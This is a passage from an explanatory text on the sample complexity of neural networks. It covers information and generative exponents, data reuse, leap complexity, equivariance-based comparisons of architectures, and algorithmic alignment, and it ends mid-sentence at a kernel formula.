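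A network that trains on new examples at every step uses at least as many examples as steps. When Barak and colleagues instead reused a fixed training set, networks learned sparse parities from far fewer than nᵏ examples. The networks first fitted the training labels without predicting new ones, and their test error fell only much later, a pattern called grokking.

### One hidden direction and the information exponent

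For some targets with numerical inputs, theorists can predict from the target's formula how the sample complexity grows. Suppose an input x is a list of d independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. The target is g(x) = h(z), where z = θ·x is the position of x along a hidden direction θ of length 1. The learner has to find θ, and any method needs on the order of d examples to do so because θ has d components.

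Hermite polynomials play the role for Gaussian inputs that parities play for bits. The first four are

- He₁(z) = z
- He₂(z) = z² − 1
- He₃(z) = z³ − 3z
- He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

Any two different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated when their input z is standard normal, and any function h(z) with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials He₁, He₂, and so on. The information exponent p is the lowest index in that sum with a nonzero weight. The function z³ has p = 1 because it equals He₃ + 3He₁. Subtracting 3z leaves He₃, which has p = 3.

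*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed that p determines the sample complexity of one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for a single step. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows like d for p = 1 or 2, and like d^(p−1) for larger p.

For the third Hermite polynomial, a short calculation gives d². Let a be the overlap between a unit's weights and θ, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means perfectly aligned. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000. With step size γ, an average step raises the overlap by about γa². Each step also adds random movement in all the other directions, which lowers the overlap by about γ²da. For the gain to exceed this loss, γ must be below a/d, or about d^(−3/2) at the start.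 Growth at rate γa² takes about 1/(γa) steps to make the overlap large, and

1/(γa) ≈ d^(3/2) × d^(1/2) = d².

At d = 1,000, this is a million examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Ben Arous and colleagues found that, except for the simplest targets, training uses almost all the data in this initial search. Once the overlap is clearly above zero, the rest of the training is fast.

### Reusing examples and the generative exponent

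With squared error, the label y enters the one-pass gradient only as y multiplied by some function of the input, so one-pass training uses only correlations with the label. If we treat an average over m examples as a query with tolerance 1/√m, any efficient method with this restriction needs about d^(p/2) examples. For He₃ and d = 1,000, that is about 32,000 examples.

A learner that can transform the labels first can do much better. The label He₃(z) is uncorrelated with z, but the average of He₃(z)³·z is 324, so cubing the labels gives a target with information exponent 1. The generative exponent p* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced it to compare efficient methods with brute-force search. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki,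 2026) states that p* is 2 for even polynomials, such as He₄, and 1 for all other polynomials. Some functions that aren't polynomials have a larger p*, and for every whole number there is a smooth function with that generative exponent.

The transformation arises on its own when gradient descent takes two steps on the same example. Suppose a unit starts with zero weights. The first step adds a multiple of y·x to the weights, so when the unit processes x again, its weighted sum is a multiple of y. The next gradient is the product of y, x and the slope of the activation function at that sum, so it contains a nonlinear function of y, which can include terms such as y² and y³.

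Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, compared reusing a batch with drawing a new one at each step, using d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. When the target was He₃, two steps on the same batch gave the weights a clear overlap with the hidden direction θ. With new batches, the overlap stayed near zero, although the network saw more data. Neither method found the direction when the target was He₄. Even targets have the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the label reveals which way θ points, and Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps on batches of order d is enough.

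Accurate prediction requires more than finding the hidden direction. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can reach low test error on any polynomial of one hidden direction with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. The proof trains the layers one at a time and uses specially chosen activation functions. In a simulation with an ordinary ReLU network and the target He₃, training on a fixed sample also reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

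| Method for He₃ | Growth | At d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass gradient descent | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Best efficient method that uses only correlations with the label | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Gradient descent with reused batches | d | 1,000 |

The last column compares growth rates, so it can't be used to decide how much data to collect. Dandi and colleagues used 3d examples just to find the direction.

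Transforming the labels doesn't help when they take only two values. If every label is +1 or −1, any function of the label is a rescaled and shifted copy of it, so squaring or cubing the labels of a parity adds no information.

### The effect of the learning rate

Reusing data helps only if the steps are large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, analyse a method that takes two steps on each example. It updates the output layer with learning rate η and then the first layer with a smaller one. The combined update contains y², multiplied by η. Squaring He₃ lowers its information exponent from 3 to 2, and the number of examples needed is, up to logarithms, the smaller of

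d² and d/η².

The two are equal at η = 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,000. With η = 0.01, the y² term is too weak to matter, and the method needs about a million examples, as one-pass training does. With η = 0.1 it needs about 100,000, and with η close to 1 it needs only about 1,000. Simulations with a single unit and d = 50 showed the same two regimes. The method that Lee and colleagues study, which takes both steps on the same weights, has a similar threshold.

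This may explain a puzzle about gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow on a fixed training set reuses all the data throughout training, yet the best proven upper bounds on the number of examples it needs still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues expected gradient flow to benefit from reuse as well. Whether it does is still an open question, because the true number of examples may be much lower than those bounds.

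The theorem of Tsiolis and colleagues assumes Gaussian inputs, a single hidden direction θ, and an update that is a polynomial of fixed degree. The activation function must also match the target well enough for the strongest term in the update to pull the weights towards θ. The main result concerns the first clear overlap between the weights and θ, and further results in the paper extend it to accurate prediction. Under these assumptions, changing one number in the training settings changes the growth rate from d² to nearly d.

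### Several hidden directions

When a target depends on several hidden variables, finding one of them can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with leap complexity. They write the target as a sum of products of variables and add the products one at a time, in the best possible order. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any product brings in. For example, with inputs of +1 and −1:

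- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1, because each product adds one new variable.
- z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4, because all four variables arrive together.

With Gaussian inputs, the products are made of Hermite polynomials, and a new variable that appears in He₃ counts three times toward the leap. When the target depends on a single hidden variable, its leap equals its information exponent.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training needs about d^(L−1) steps for a target of leap L, or about d if L is 1. With d = 100, that is about 100 steps for the staircase-like sum above and a million for the single product. The finite-class bound is higher for the sum, however. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is 214 examples for the sums and 182 for the products, because the order of the variables matters in a sum and there are therefore 24 times as many possible sums as products. The sum also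 has the longer formula, but the extra terms make it easier for gradient descent because learning one variable helps it find the next.

In an experiment with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables. The error fell in stages as the network learned one term after another, with long plateaus in between. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on certain targets with Gaussian inputs, where the leaps grow during training. The general conjecture excludes a negligible set of special coefficients, because some sums with leap 1 are known to be harder. They also conjectured that reusing data could reduce the number of examples only to about d^(L/2). Dandi and colleagues disproved this with targets such as He₃, which a network that reuses batches can learn from about d examples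 instead of the conjectured d^1.5.

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, combine the two ideas. Their exponent k* is the largest leap that remains when the learner can transform the labels and use the directions it has already found. They prove that about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if k* is below 2, are enough to find all the hidden directions, and that the broad family of methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data cannot succeed with fewer. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that no efficient method can. The algorithm that reaches the bound extracts the directions from a large matrix, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent can reach it too.

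Polynomials, ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden directions, and intersections of half-spaces all have k* of at most 2. The exception is Gaussian parity, the sign of z₁z₂…zᵣ, which has k* = r. With d = 1,000, learning it takes on the order of a million examples for r = 4 and a billion for r = 6.

Damian and colleagues also show that almost every linear mixing of the hidden variables makes such hard targets easier by lowering k* to 2 or less. One such target is the sign of a product of three variables. If the second and third have a correlation of 0.5, their signs agree on two-thirds of inputs, and on those inputs the label is the sign of the first variable. The learner can therefore find the first variable from its correlation with the label.

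Any nonzero correlation between the second and third variables improves the growth rate, but the improvement may be useless in practice. With a correlation of 0.01, the label's correlation with the sign of the first variable is about 0.006, and detecting it multiplies the required sample by roughly 25,000. Ignoring constants, that means about 25 million examples at d = 1,000, compared with about 32,000 for the general method on the exact parity. The theory also assumes that the number of hidden directions stays fixed as d grows, and Damian and colleagues give an example where they expect the constant to grow exponentially with that number.

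*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that when labels are very noisy, efficient methods can need far more data than brute-force search, even for targets where the generative exponent predicts no such gap.

### The chance that a random network already matches

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) estimates sample complexity without following the training process. The estimate is based on how likely a network with random weights is to compute something close to the target. The less likely this is, the more data it should take to find such a network.

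They model the trained network as a random draw from all possible networks, weighted by how well each fits the data. This Bayesian model is a common approximation to a network after very long training with noise. Let q be the probability that a network with random weights matches the target closely. Let v be the average squared error of a random network, and let κ be the amount of noise that the model allows for. After m examples, the probability that the trained network matches the target is at most

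q·e^(vm/(2κ)).

Two steps lead to this bound. Training multiplies the weight of each network by a factor between 0 and 1, depending on its fit, and then divides by the average factor so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average factor is at least e^(−vm/(2κ)), by Jensen's inequality, so no network's probability can grow by more than e^(vm/(2κ)). The trained network is therefore unlikely to match the target unless m is close to

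(2κ/v)·ln(1/q).

With v = 2 and κ = 1, a match that occurs once in 10¹⁰⁰ random networks requires about 230 examples. The same logarithm appears in the Occam bound, with the target's prior weight in place of q. The random network acts as a prior, and the architecture determines which functions are more likely. Unlike the Occam bound, which gives a sufficient number of examples, this bound gives a necessary number.

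The probability q is usually too hard to compute, so Rubin and colleagues estimate its logarithm by comparing the ways a random network could match the target. One way for a two-layer network with N hidden units to match He₃ is for M of the units to align with the hidden direction by chance. Each alignment contributes about d to the logarithm, and the output layer contributes about N/M, because its weights must be larger when fewer units carry the signal. The total, Md + N/M, is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is about 2√(Nd). If N grows in proportion to d, the estimate is on the order of d examples. If no unit aligns, it is on the order of d³.

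Experiments with two-layer networks matched the predicted growth in proportion to d and the predicted number of aligned units. The method also correctly predicted how the sample size grows for three-layer networks and for an attention layer, the component that lets language models relate different parts of a text. These predictions are useful because exact calculations are infeasible for such architectures. However, the experiments counted learning as successful once the network's alignment with the target exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a full match, so they show the sample size at which learning starts, not the size needed for accurate prediction. The bound also becomes uninformative as κ approaches zero, when the network fits its training labels exactly.

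The estimate ignores how long training takes to find a matching network. Barak and colleagues note that the chance that a random network correlates with a sparse parity is exponentially small in n. If the chance were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for 100 bits, the formula with v = 2 and κ = 1 would require only about 69 examples, however hard it was to find such a network.

### The same target with another method or other inputs

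Although these exponents are computed from the target's formula, they measure its difficulty only for methods that share a symmetry. A network with random initial weights treats all directions alike, so its sample complexity doesn't depend on which direction is the hidden one. A network that starts near θ can skip most of the search. Partial knowledge of θ also helps. Awano and Suzuki show that if the initial weights lie in an s-dimensional subspace that contains θ, one-pass training needs about d^(p/2)·s^((p−2)/2) examples. With p = 3, d = 1,000 and s = 100, that is about 316,000 instead of a million.

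Changing the training method can reverse which of two targets is easier to learn. One-pass training learns the Hermite polynomial He₂ from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and He₃ from about d², where d is the input dimension. If gradient descent instead takes a few steps on a single batch of about d examples, it finds the direction of He₃ but not that of He₂, because He₂ is even.

The input distribution matters just as much. If each of 100 bits is a one with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, the five bits that determine a parity label become detectable from averages over examples. With bits and labels coded as +1 and −1, the label has a covariance of about 0.05 with each of the five bits and zero with every other bit, so an average over 10,000 examples is precise enough to identify the five.

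Multiplying every input by 1.05 lowers the information exponent of He₃ from 3 to 1, because the target z³ − 3z then has a correlation of about 0.11 with the position along the hidden direction. One-pass training then needs a number of examples proportional to d, although the target's formula is unchanged.

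## Comparing whole architectures

A target's sample complexity also depends on the network's architecture. The best-studied comparison is between fully connected and convolutional networks. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input number. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch of the image, and all units use the same weights, so one set of weights can detect an edge or an ear anywhere in a photograph. On image tasks, convolutional networks usually do much better with the same training data.

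### Why representation does not settle the question

A fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting its weights to zero outside each patch and using the same weights inside every patch. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) point out in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* that the advantage of convolutional networks therefore can't come from the functions they can represent.

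Another common explanation is that convolutional networks have fewer weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained networks of both kinds with two, four or six layers and various widths. The convolutional networks had a clear advantage regardless of the number of weights, and having many weights did not hurt accuracy.

Fully connected networks can imitate convolutional ones, which makes it difficult to prove that they need more examples. A training algorithm could keep the unneeded weights at zero and the others equal wherever a convolutional network shares them. The fully connected network would then learn exactly what a convolutional network learns from the same sample. The algorithm could even ignore the sample and output the target. A proof therefore has to restrict the training algorithm, and the restriction should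 still allow the methods people use. Following every step of gradient descent in a deep network is usually too hard, so researchers rely on a symmetry that many training methods share.

### Equivariant training

Suppose we rotate every training input in the same way, keep the labels and train again. Training is equivariant under rotations if the new function gives every rotated input the label that the old function gave the original:

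A(US)(Ux) = A(S)(x).

Here U is the rotation, with reflections also counted as rotations, and US is the sample with rotated inputs. If training involves random choices, the two sides only need to have the same probability distribution. The rotation acts on the list of input numbers rather than turning the picture, so it can mix the brightness of pixels in opposite corners.

Gradient descent on a fully connected network has this property. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights B. Suppose a second network has first-layer weights BUᵀ, where Uᵀ reverses the rotation U, and the same weights in every other layer. When it is trained on the rotated inputs, its first layer computes BUᵀUx = Bx, so every layer produces the same output as in the original network. Each training step changes BUᵀ by the original change multiplied by Uᵀ, so the two networks continue to match. If the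 initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, B and BUᵀ are equally likely starting points.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) lists the symmetries of several training methods. Stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected network is equivariant under rotations, with or without momentum. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, is equivariant only under smaller groups of transformations, such as reordering the inputs or flipping their signs. If someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a fully connected network trained by either method learns the scrambled photographs as well as the originals. A convolutional network loses much of its advantage because its patches no longer contain neighbouring pixels.

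Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, whose joint distribution stays the same under every rotation. If an equivariant learner succeeds on g with m examples, it also succeeds on every rotated version of g with m examples. Its sample complexity for g is therefore at least what the best learner needs for the class of all rotated versions of g under this distribution. A learner that always outputs g is no longer a counterexample, because it would output g even when a rotated version had labeled the examples.

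Li and colleagues give a simple example in which each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of the nonzero number. Suppose no training input has its nonzero number in position 7. Flipping the sign of position 7 then leaves the training set unchanged but swaps the two inputs that use this position. An equivariant learner must treat these two inputs alike, but their labels are opposite, so it is wrong on them half the time. With d = 1,000, it needs at least 2,302 examples to bring its average error down to 5 per cent, while a learner with a single weight shared by all positions needs one. The argument uses only sign flips, so it also applies to Adam.

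### A gap that grows with the square of the input size

The main result of the same paper concerns inputs of 2d independent standard normal numbers. The label says whether the squares of the first d numbers have a larger sum than the squares of the last d. For some fixed error level, every rotation-equivariant method needs Ω(d²) examples, however wide or deep the fully connected network is. A two-layer convolutional network needs only

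O((log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε),

which doesn't depend on d.

The d² comes from the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in d dimensions. Let a and b be the two halves of the input. Replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 is a rotation in the sense used here, and it turns the difference between the two sums of squares into 2a·b, where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating b separately then gives 2a·(Vb), where V can be any rotation in d dimensions. Specifying V takes d(d − 1)/2 angles, or 4,950 for d = 100, and the number of clearly different targets grows exponentially with the number of angles. Each yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information, so the learner needs at least as many labels as the base-2 logarithm of the number of targets, which is on the order of d².

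The convolutional network avoids this search because it pools its units over each half of the input. It then has little to learn except how to weight the two halves, and gradient descent on the second layer alone is enough.

Andrew Ng used rotations for a similar argument in 2004. His method can find a hard task only after the training algorithm is fixed, so a task that is hard at one learning rate might be easy at another. Li and colleagues' single task is hard for all rotation-equivariant methods, because the normal distribution does not change under rotation.

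The result for Adam uses a different task. Each input is a ring of d pixels with two white ones, which are either next to each other or have one black pixel between them. With d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 1/8, every method that is equivariant under reordering of the pixels needs at least 100 examples, while any convolutional network of the right form that fits the sample succeeds with five. These bounds include their constants, so they are actual numbers of examples.

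### A signal hidden in one of many patches

Lahoti and colleagues object that the sum-of-squares task depends on how two halves of the input interact, while the label of a photograph usually depends on an object that can appear anywhere. They designed a task closer to labeling photographs. Each input has k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown pattern of length 1, multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. Normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the input. With k = 16 and d = 64, the input could be a 32-by-32-pixel image divided into 16 squares.

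They compare three networks, each with k hidden units whose outputs are added together:

- In the fully connected network, every unit has a weight for each of the kd input numbers.
- In the locally connected network, each unit receives one patch and has its own d weights.
- In the convolutional network, each unit receives one patch and all units share the same d weights.

A unit outputs zero if its weighted sum is below a threshold in size, which lets the network ignore patches that contain only noise.

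The table shows how the number of examples grows for a fixed average loss. The figures are for k = 16 and d = 64, and they leave out constants, logarithms and the noise factor σ².

| Network | Weights | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 64 | none given | k + d = 80 |
| Locally connected | 1,024 | kd = 1,024 | k(k + d) = 1,280 |
| Fully connected | 16,384 | k²d = 16,384 | none given |

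The locally connected network has both kinds of bound, so the results separate it from each of the others.

For the fully connected network, training is equivariant under every rotation of all 1,024 input numbers. After such a rotation, the 16 positions of the pattern become 16 perpendicular directions with no other relation to one another. Knowing 15 of them would narrow the last one only to the remaining 1,009 dimensions. The network therefore has to estimate the directions almost independently, and only about one example in 16 is useful for each. Estimating one direction in about kd dimensions takes on the order of σ²kd useful examples, so estimating all k directions takes on the order of σ²k²d examples in total.

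Training the locally connected network is equivariant under a smaller set of transformations, which rotate each patch separately or exchange whole patches. There are still k directions to estimate, but each lies in only d dimensions, so the total is σ²kd examples. For the convolutional network, the rotation must be the same in every patch. This leaves one direction to estimate, in d dimensions, and every example helps to find it. One would expect σ²d examples. The upper bound has an extra k, which Lahoti and colleagues attribute to their analysis of gradient descent.

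The upper bounds come from two steps of gradient descent, each on half the sample. After the first step, the weights have a weak overlap with the pattern, on the order of √((k + d)/(kd)), or 0.28 here. The threshold can then filter out the patches that contain only noise, and the second step recovers most of the pattern. This method is equivariant, so the upper and lower bounds apply to the same kind of training.

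The formulas show when the architecture matters. In both comparisons the gap is a factor of kd/(k + d), or 12.8 in this example. With a single patch, the three networks are identical and the gap disappears. The figures in the table are not estimates of how much data to collect, because the theorems assume that k and d are large and that σ is at most about 1/√k. The guarantee for the locally connected network also requires at least 80k·ln(kd) examples, about 8,900 here, whatever the noise.

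Sharing weights helps here because the pattern's position varies. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study targets that depend on a few consecutive bits in a fixed place, and their guarantee for convolutional networks also holds for locally connected ones. Fully connected networks do much worse. With 1,000 bits, there are 991 ways to choose ten consecutive positions, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose any ten. A fully connected network with symmetric initial weights treats all sets of ten positions alike, so the parity of ten neighbouring bits is as hard for it to learn as the parity of any other ten. This result concerns computation rather than sample complexity, because the initial gradient is so small that gradient descent makes no progress unless the network is enormous.

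### Transformers, recurrent networks and feedforward networks

The transformer is the architecture behind most large language models. Its attention layers let each position in a sequence draw information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. Several attention heads can do this in parallel. A recurrent network processes the sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

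*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) compares these architectures on a retrieval task. The input is a sequence of N items, each with d numbers and pointers to q positions in the sequence. The correct output for an item is an unknown function of the numbers at those positions. For example, when q = 1, the output for each item can be a weighted sum of the numbers in the item it points to, and the learner has to discover the weights. In an easier version, every item points to the same item.

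| Network | Different pointers for each item | Same pointers for every item |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with q heads | almost independent of N | almost independent of N |
| Recurrent | at least Nᶜ, for some c > 0 | almost independent of N |
| Feedforward | at least Nd | at least Nd |

The transformer gives each position a code and finds the position whose code matches the pointer. The same matching rule works everywhere in the sequence, so a longer sequence adds very little to learn.

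The feedforward network begins with a fully connected layer. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, leaves the weights of each first-layer unit as a combination of the training inputs. With n examples, these weights can cover at most n of the Nd directions in the input space, while the target can depend on all of them because a pointer can select any item. For q = 1 and normally distributed inputs, the average squared error on the worst target is therefore at least

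1 − n/(Nd),

compared with 1 for always predicting zero. With N = 100 and d = 10, a network trained on 500 examples has an error of at least 0.5, however wide it is.

If every item has its own pointer, a recurrent network's hidden state must preserve information about nearly the whole sequence. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that this requires large weights or an extremely wide network. Memorising a small training set takes smaller weights, so a learner that selects the smallest weights that fit the data will memorise instead of finding the general rule. When all items share the same pointers, the hidden state needs to keep only q items, so this problem does not arise.

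These results assume that training finds the best fit to the sample among transformer weights of limited size, and the smallest recurrent network weights that fit well enough. The proofs don't show that gradient descent finds either. The transformer receives suitable position codes in advance, although the other networks may process the pointers in any way. A one-layer transformer with too few heads can't represent some of these targets, even with unlimited data. The theorem for recurrent networks doesn't give a value for c. If c were 0.1, a sequence a million times longer would need only about four times as many examples.

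In small experiments with q = 1 and d = 10, recurrent and feedforward networks needed many more examples than transformers on long sequences. In the easier version, recurrent networks came close to transformers. But in the harder version, an error of 0.7 counted as success, and that is not much better than always predicting zero.

VC dimension can provide an upper bound on the number of examples one architecture needs, but not the lower bound for a competing network that such a comparison also requires. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that transformers with L layers, W weights and inputs of length T have VC dimension at most O(LW log(TW)), and gives a nearly matching lower bound. With a million weights, increasing the length from a thousand to a million raises this upper bound by only a third. The result covers hard attention, which uses only the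 best-matching positions, and doesn't account for the difficulty of finding weights that fit the data. For the competing network, a lower bound from VC dimension applies to the hardest target in its class, which may have nothing to do with retrieval.

### From constructed tasks to natural data

A small change to a constructed task can reverse the ranking. Suppose the label in Lahoti and colleagues' task is reversed whenever the pattern appears in the lower half of the picture. Their convolutional network applies the same function to every patch and adds up the results, so its output can't depend on where the pattern is. It is now wrong half the time, however many examples it gets. The locally connected network needs exactly as many examples as before, because its training is equivariant to reversing the signs in some patches. So the theorems support convolutional networks for natural images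 only to the extent that an object's meaning doesn't depend on its position.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness. If someone scrambled the pixels of many photographs in the same way, a learner could use these similarities to work out much of the original layout without labels. Such a learner could be equivariant under reordering and still take advantage of locality. With independent normal inputs, only the labels contain information about which pixels belong together. Equivariance alone is therefore not enough to extend the lower bound for the sum-of-squares task to photographs. One would also have to show that ordinary training fails to use the structure of the inputs.

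The argument also applies to targets that were not designed to suit an architecture. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) applies it to a classical function from number theory, whose value at a whole number depends on that number's prime factors. The paper uses equivariance to turn lower bounds for a class of functions into lower bounds for one fixed function, including for learners limited to statistical queries.

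Experiments with photographs fill only part of the gap. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images but labelled each image artificially, by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks did consistently better than fully connected ones, so the advantage on this kind of target doesn't require normally distributed inputs. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used the real categories and also found an advantage, but they compared accuracy on a fixed training set, which doesn't show how many more examples a fully connected network would need to reach the same accuracy.

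*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) notes that most earlier experiments on built-in symmetry have this limitation. It instead measures how sample complexity changes with the number of transformations built into a network. It also tests a control network with the same number of wrong transformations. If the control needed just as few examples, the saving could not come from a match between the architecture and the target.

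## Module-level learnability and algorithmic alignment

The comparisons of architectures above treat each network as a single learner, but many networks consist of smaller trainable modules, each with its own sample complexity. Xu and colleagues propose that a network learns a task from few examples if it can carry out an algorithm for the task while each module learns only an easy step. They call this property algorithmic alignment.

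### Three ways to process a set of objects

The inputs in their work are sets of objects, such as towns or game characters. A list of numbers X describes each object. Three architectures combine these lists in different ways:

- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a fully connected network that receives all the descriptions as one long list.
- A Deep Sets network applies one MLP to each object separately, adds up the results and gives the total to a second MLP. Its output is MLP₂(Σ MLP₁(X)), where the sum runs over the objects.
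- A graph neural network applies an MLP to every pair of objects. In each round, object s gets a new list of numbers, h(s) = Σ MLP₁(h(s), h(t)), where the sum runs over all objects t. After the last round, a second MLP turns the sum of all the lists into the output.

MLPs, Deep Sets and graph networks can all approximate any continuous function of a set of objects whose output doesn't depend on the objects' order. A graph network can imitate Deep Sets by ignoring the second object in each pair. A large MLP can imitate a graph network by containing a copy of the pair module for every pair, but it then has to learn the same step separately for each copy.

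Deep Sets have difficulty with relations between objects. Suppose a relation r(x, y), such as distance, is zero exactly when x and y are equal. Xu and colleagues prove that no function f satisfies r(x, y) = f(x) + f(y). Setting y = x gives 2f(x) = 0 for every x, so r would have to be zero for all pairs.

A Deep Sets network can still learn some tasks about pairs, because the second MLP can transform the total. For ten numbers, the sum of (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² over all ordered pairs equals 20 times the sum of the squares minus 2 times the square of the sum. The network can compute this if its first MLP returns X and X² for each number and its second MLP combines the two totals.

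### Bellman–Ford, line by line

Suppose roads connect four towns: S–A (4 km), S–B (1 km), A–B (2 km), A–C (3 km) and B–C (7 km). The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds every town's shortest distance from S. It starts with the direct roads from S. In each later round, it updates every town u by the rule

distance(u) = the smallest value of distance(v) + road(v, u) over all towns v.

The road from a town to itself has length 0, so a town can keep its old distance. A missing road counts as infinitely long.

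| Distance from S (km) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4 | 1 | none yet |
| Round 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

In round 2, the route through B shortens the distance to A from 4 km to 3 km. This shortens the distance to C only in round 3, through the route S–B–A–C.

A graph network has the same structure, so training has to supply only part of the algorithm:

| Bellman–Ford | Graph network | Must training find it? |
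|---|---|---|
| Store a distance for each town | Store a list of numbers for each object | No |
| Repeat for each round | Repeat for each layer | No |
| Go through all pairs of towns | Apply the same module to all pairs | No |
| Add the road to the old distance | Compute the module's output for a pair | Yes |
| Keep the smallest result | Combine the outputs for each object | Only if the network adds them up |

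An MLP that receives the whole map as one list has to learn every line of this table.

The last line depends on the design of the network. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, considers a graph network that takes the minimum of the module's outputs instead of their sum. The module then only has to learn the addition distance(v) + road(v, u).

The networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments use a sum, so their modules also have to produce the minimum. One way to do this is to turn each candidate distance c into e^(−10c), add up the results, take the logarithm and divide by −10. For the two candidates for C in round 2, 7 km and 8 km, this gives 7 to within 0.00001. Using e^(−c) and dividing by −1 would give 6.69. A close approximation therefore needs a steep exponential, which is much more complex than an addition.

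Taking the minimum also helps with distances larger than any in the training data. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) explains that MLPs with ReLU units become nearly linear far outside their training range. A module can therefore still perform an addition there, because addition is linear, but not an exponential.

### The definition of alignment

Let g be the target function and let the network have n modules. The functions f₁, …, fₙ generate g if the network computes g when each fᵢ takes the place of module i. The network is (M, ε, δ)-algorithmically aligned with g if such functions exist and there is a learner Aᵢ for each module such that

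n · maxᵢ C_Aᵢ(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M.

Here C_Aᵢ is the sample complexity of one learner on one target, as Xu and colleagues define it. Their formula leaves out the chance of an unlucky sample. A smaller M means better alignment.

Suppose an algorithm has three steps that need 50, 80 and 400 examples. The definition multiplies the largest of these numbers by the number of steps, n, which gives M = 1,200. Numeroso adds up the sample complexities, which gives 530. If every training input comes with the correct result of each step, the same 400 inputs can train all three modules. The definition therefore overstates the number of examples the modules need, by at most a factor of n.

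Reusing a module improves alignment. If ten rounds of Bellman–Ford use ten separate modules that each need 200 examples, M is 2,000. If one such module serves all ten rounds, M is 200.

The definition is informative only if we fix the learners in advance. If we allowed learners that ignore their data and always output fᵢ, every network would align perfectly with every function it can represent.

Even with fixed learners, M depends on how we divide the task into steps. We can validly treat the whole network as one module, but M is then the sample complexity of g, so we learn nothing new. Xu and colleagues compare finding the best division to finding a function's Kolmogorov complexity, but note that any division with a reasonably small M is good enough unless we want the tightest bound.

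### How many examples a module needs

To decide which steps are easy, Xu and colleagues use a bound for very wide two-layer MLPs. It applies to targets of the form

g(x) = Σ αⱼ·(βⱼ·x)^pⱼ,

where βⱼ·x is a weighted sum of the input numbers and each power pⱼ is 1 or an even number. The printed bound is

C_A(g, ε, δ) = O((R + log(1/δ))/ε²), with R = Σ pⱼ·|αⱼ|·‖βⱼ‖^pⱼ.

Here ‖βⱼ‖ is the norm of the weight vector βⱼ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Adding two numbers has β = (1, 1) and p = 1, so R is √2, or about 1.4. Adding 100 numbers gives R = 10. For a steep function with ‖β‖ = 2 and p = 10, R is 10,240. A loop over many objects tends to need many terms or weight vectors with large norms, so by this bound it is harder to learn than a single step.

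For a module with k outputs, the bound limits each output's error to at most ε/k, so that the errors add up to at most ε. This multiplies the bound's main term by k², which is 100 for ten outputs.

The bound comes from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They study a ReLU network with random initial weights in which gradient descent changes only the first layer. If the network is wide enough, each unit's weights barely change during training, so the output is almost linear in those changes, even though it is not linear in the input.

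In this situation, the trained network depends on the inputs only through a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the kernel is

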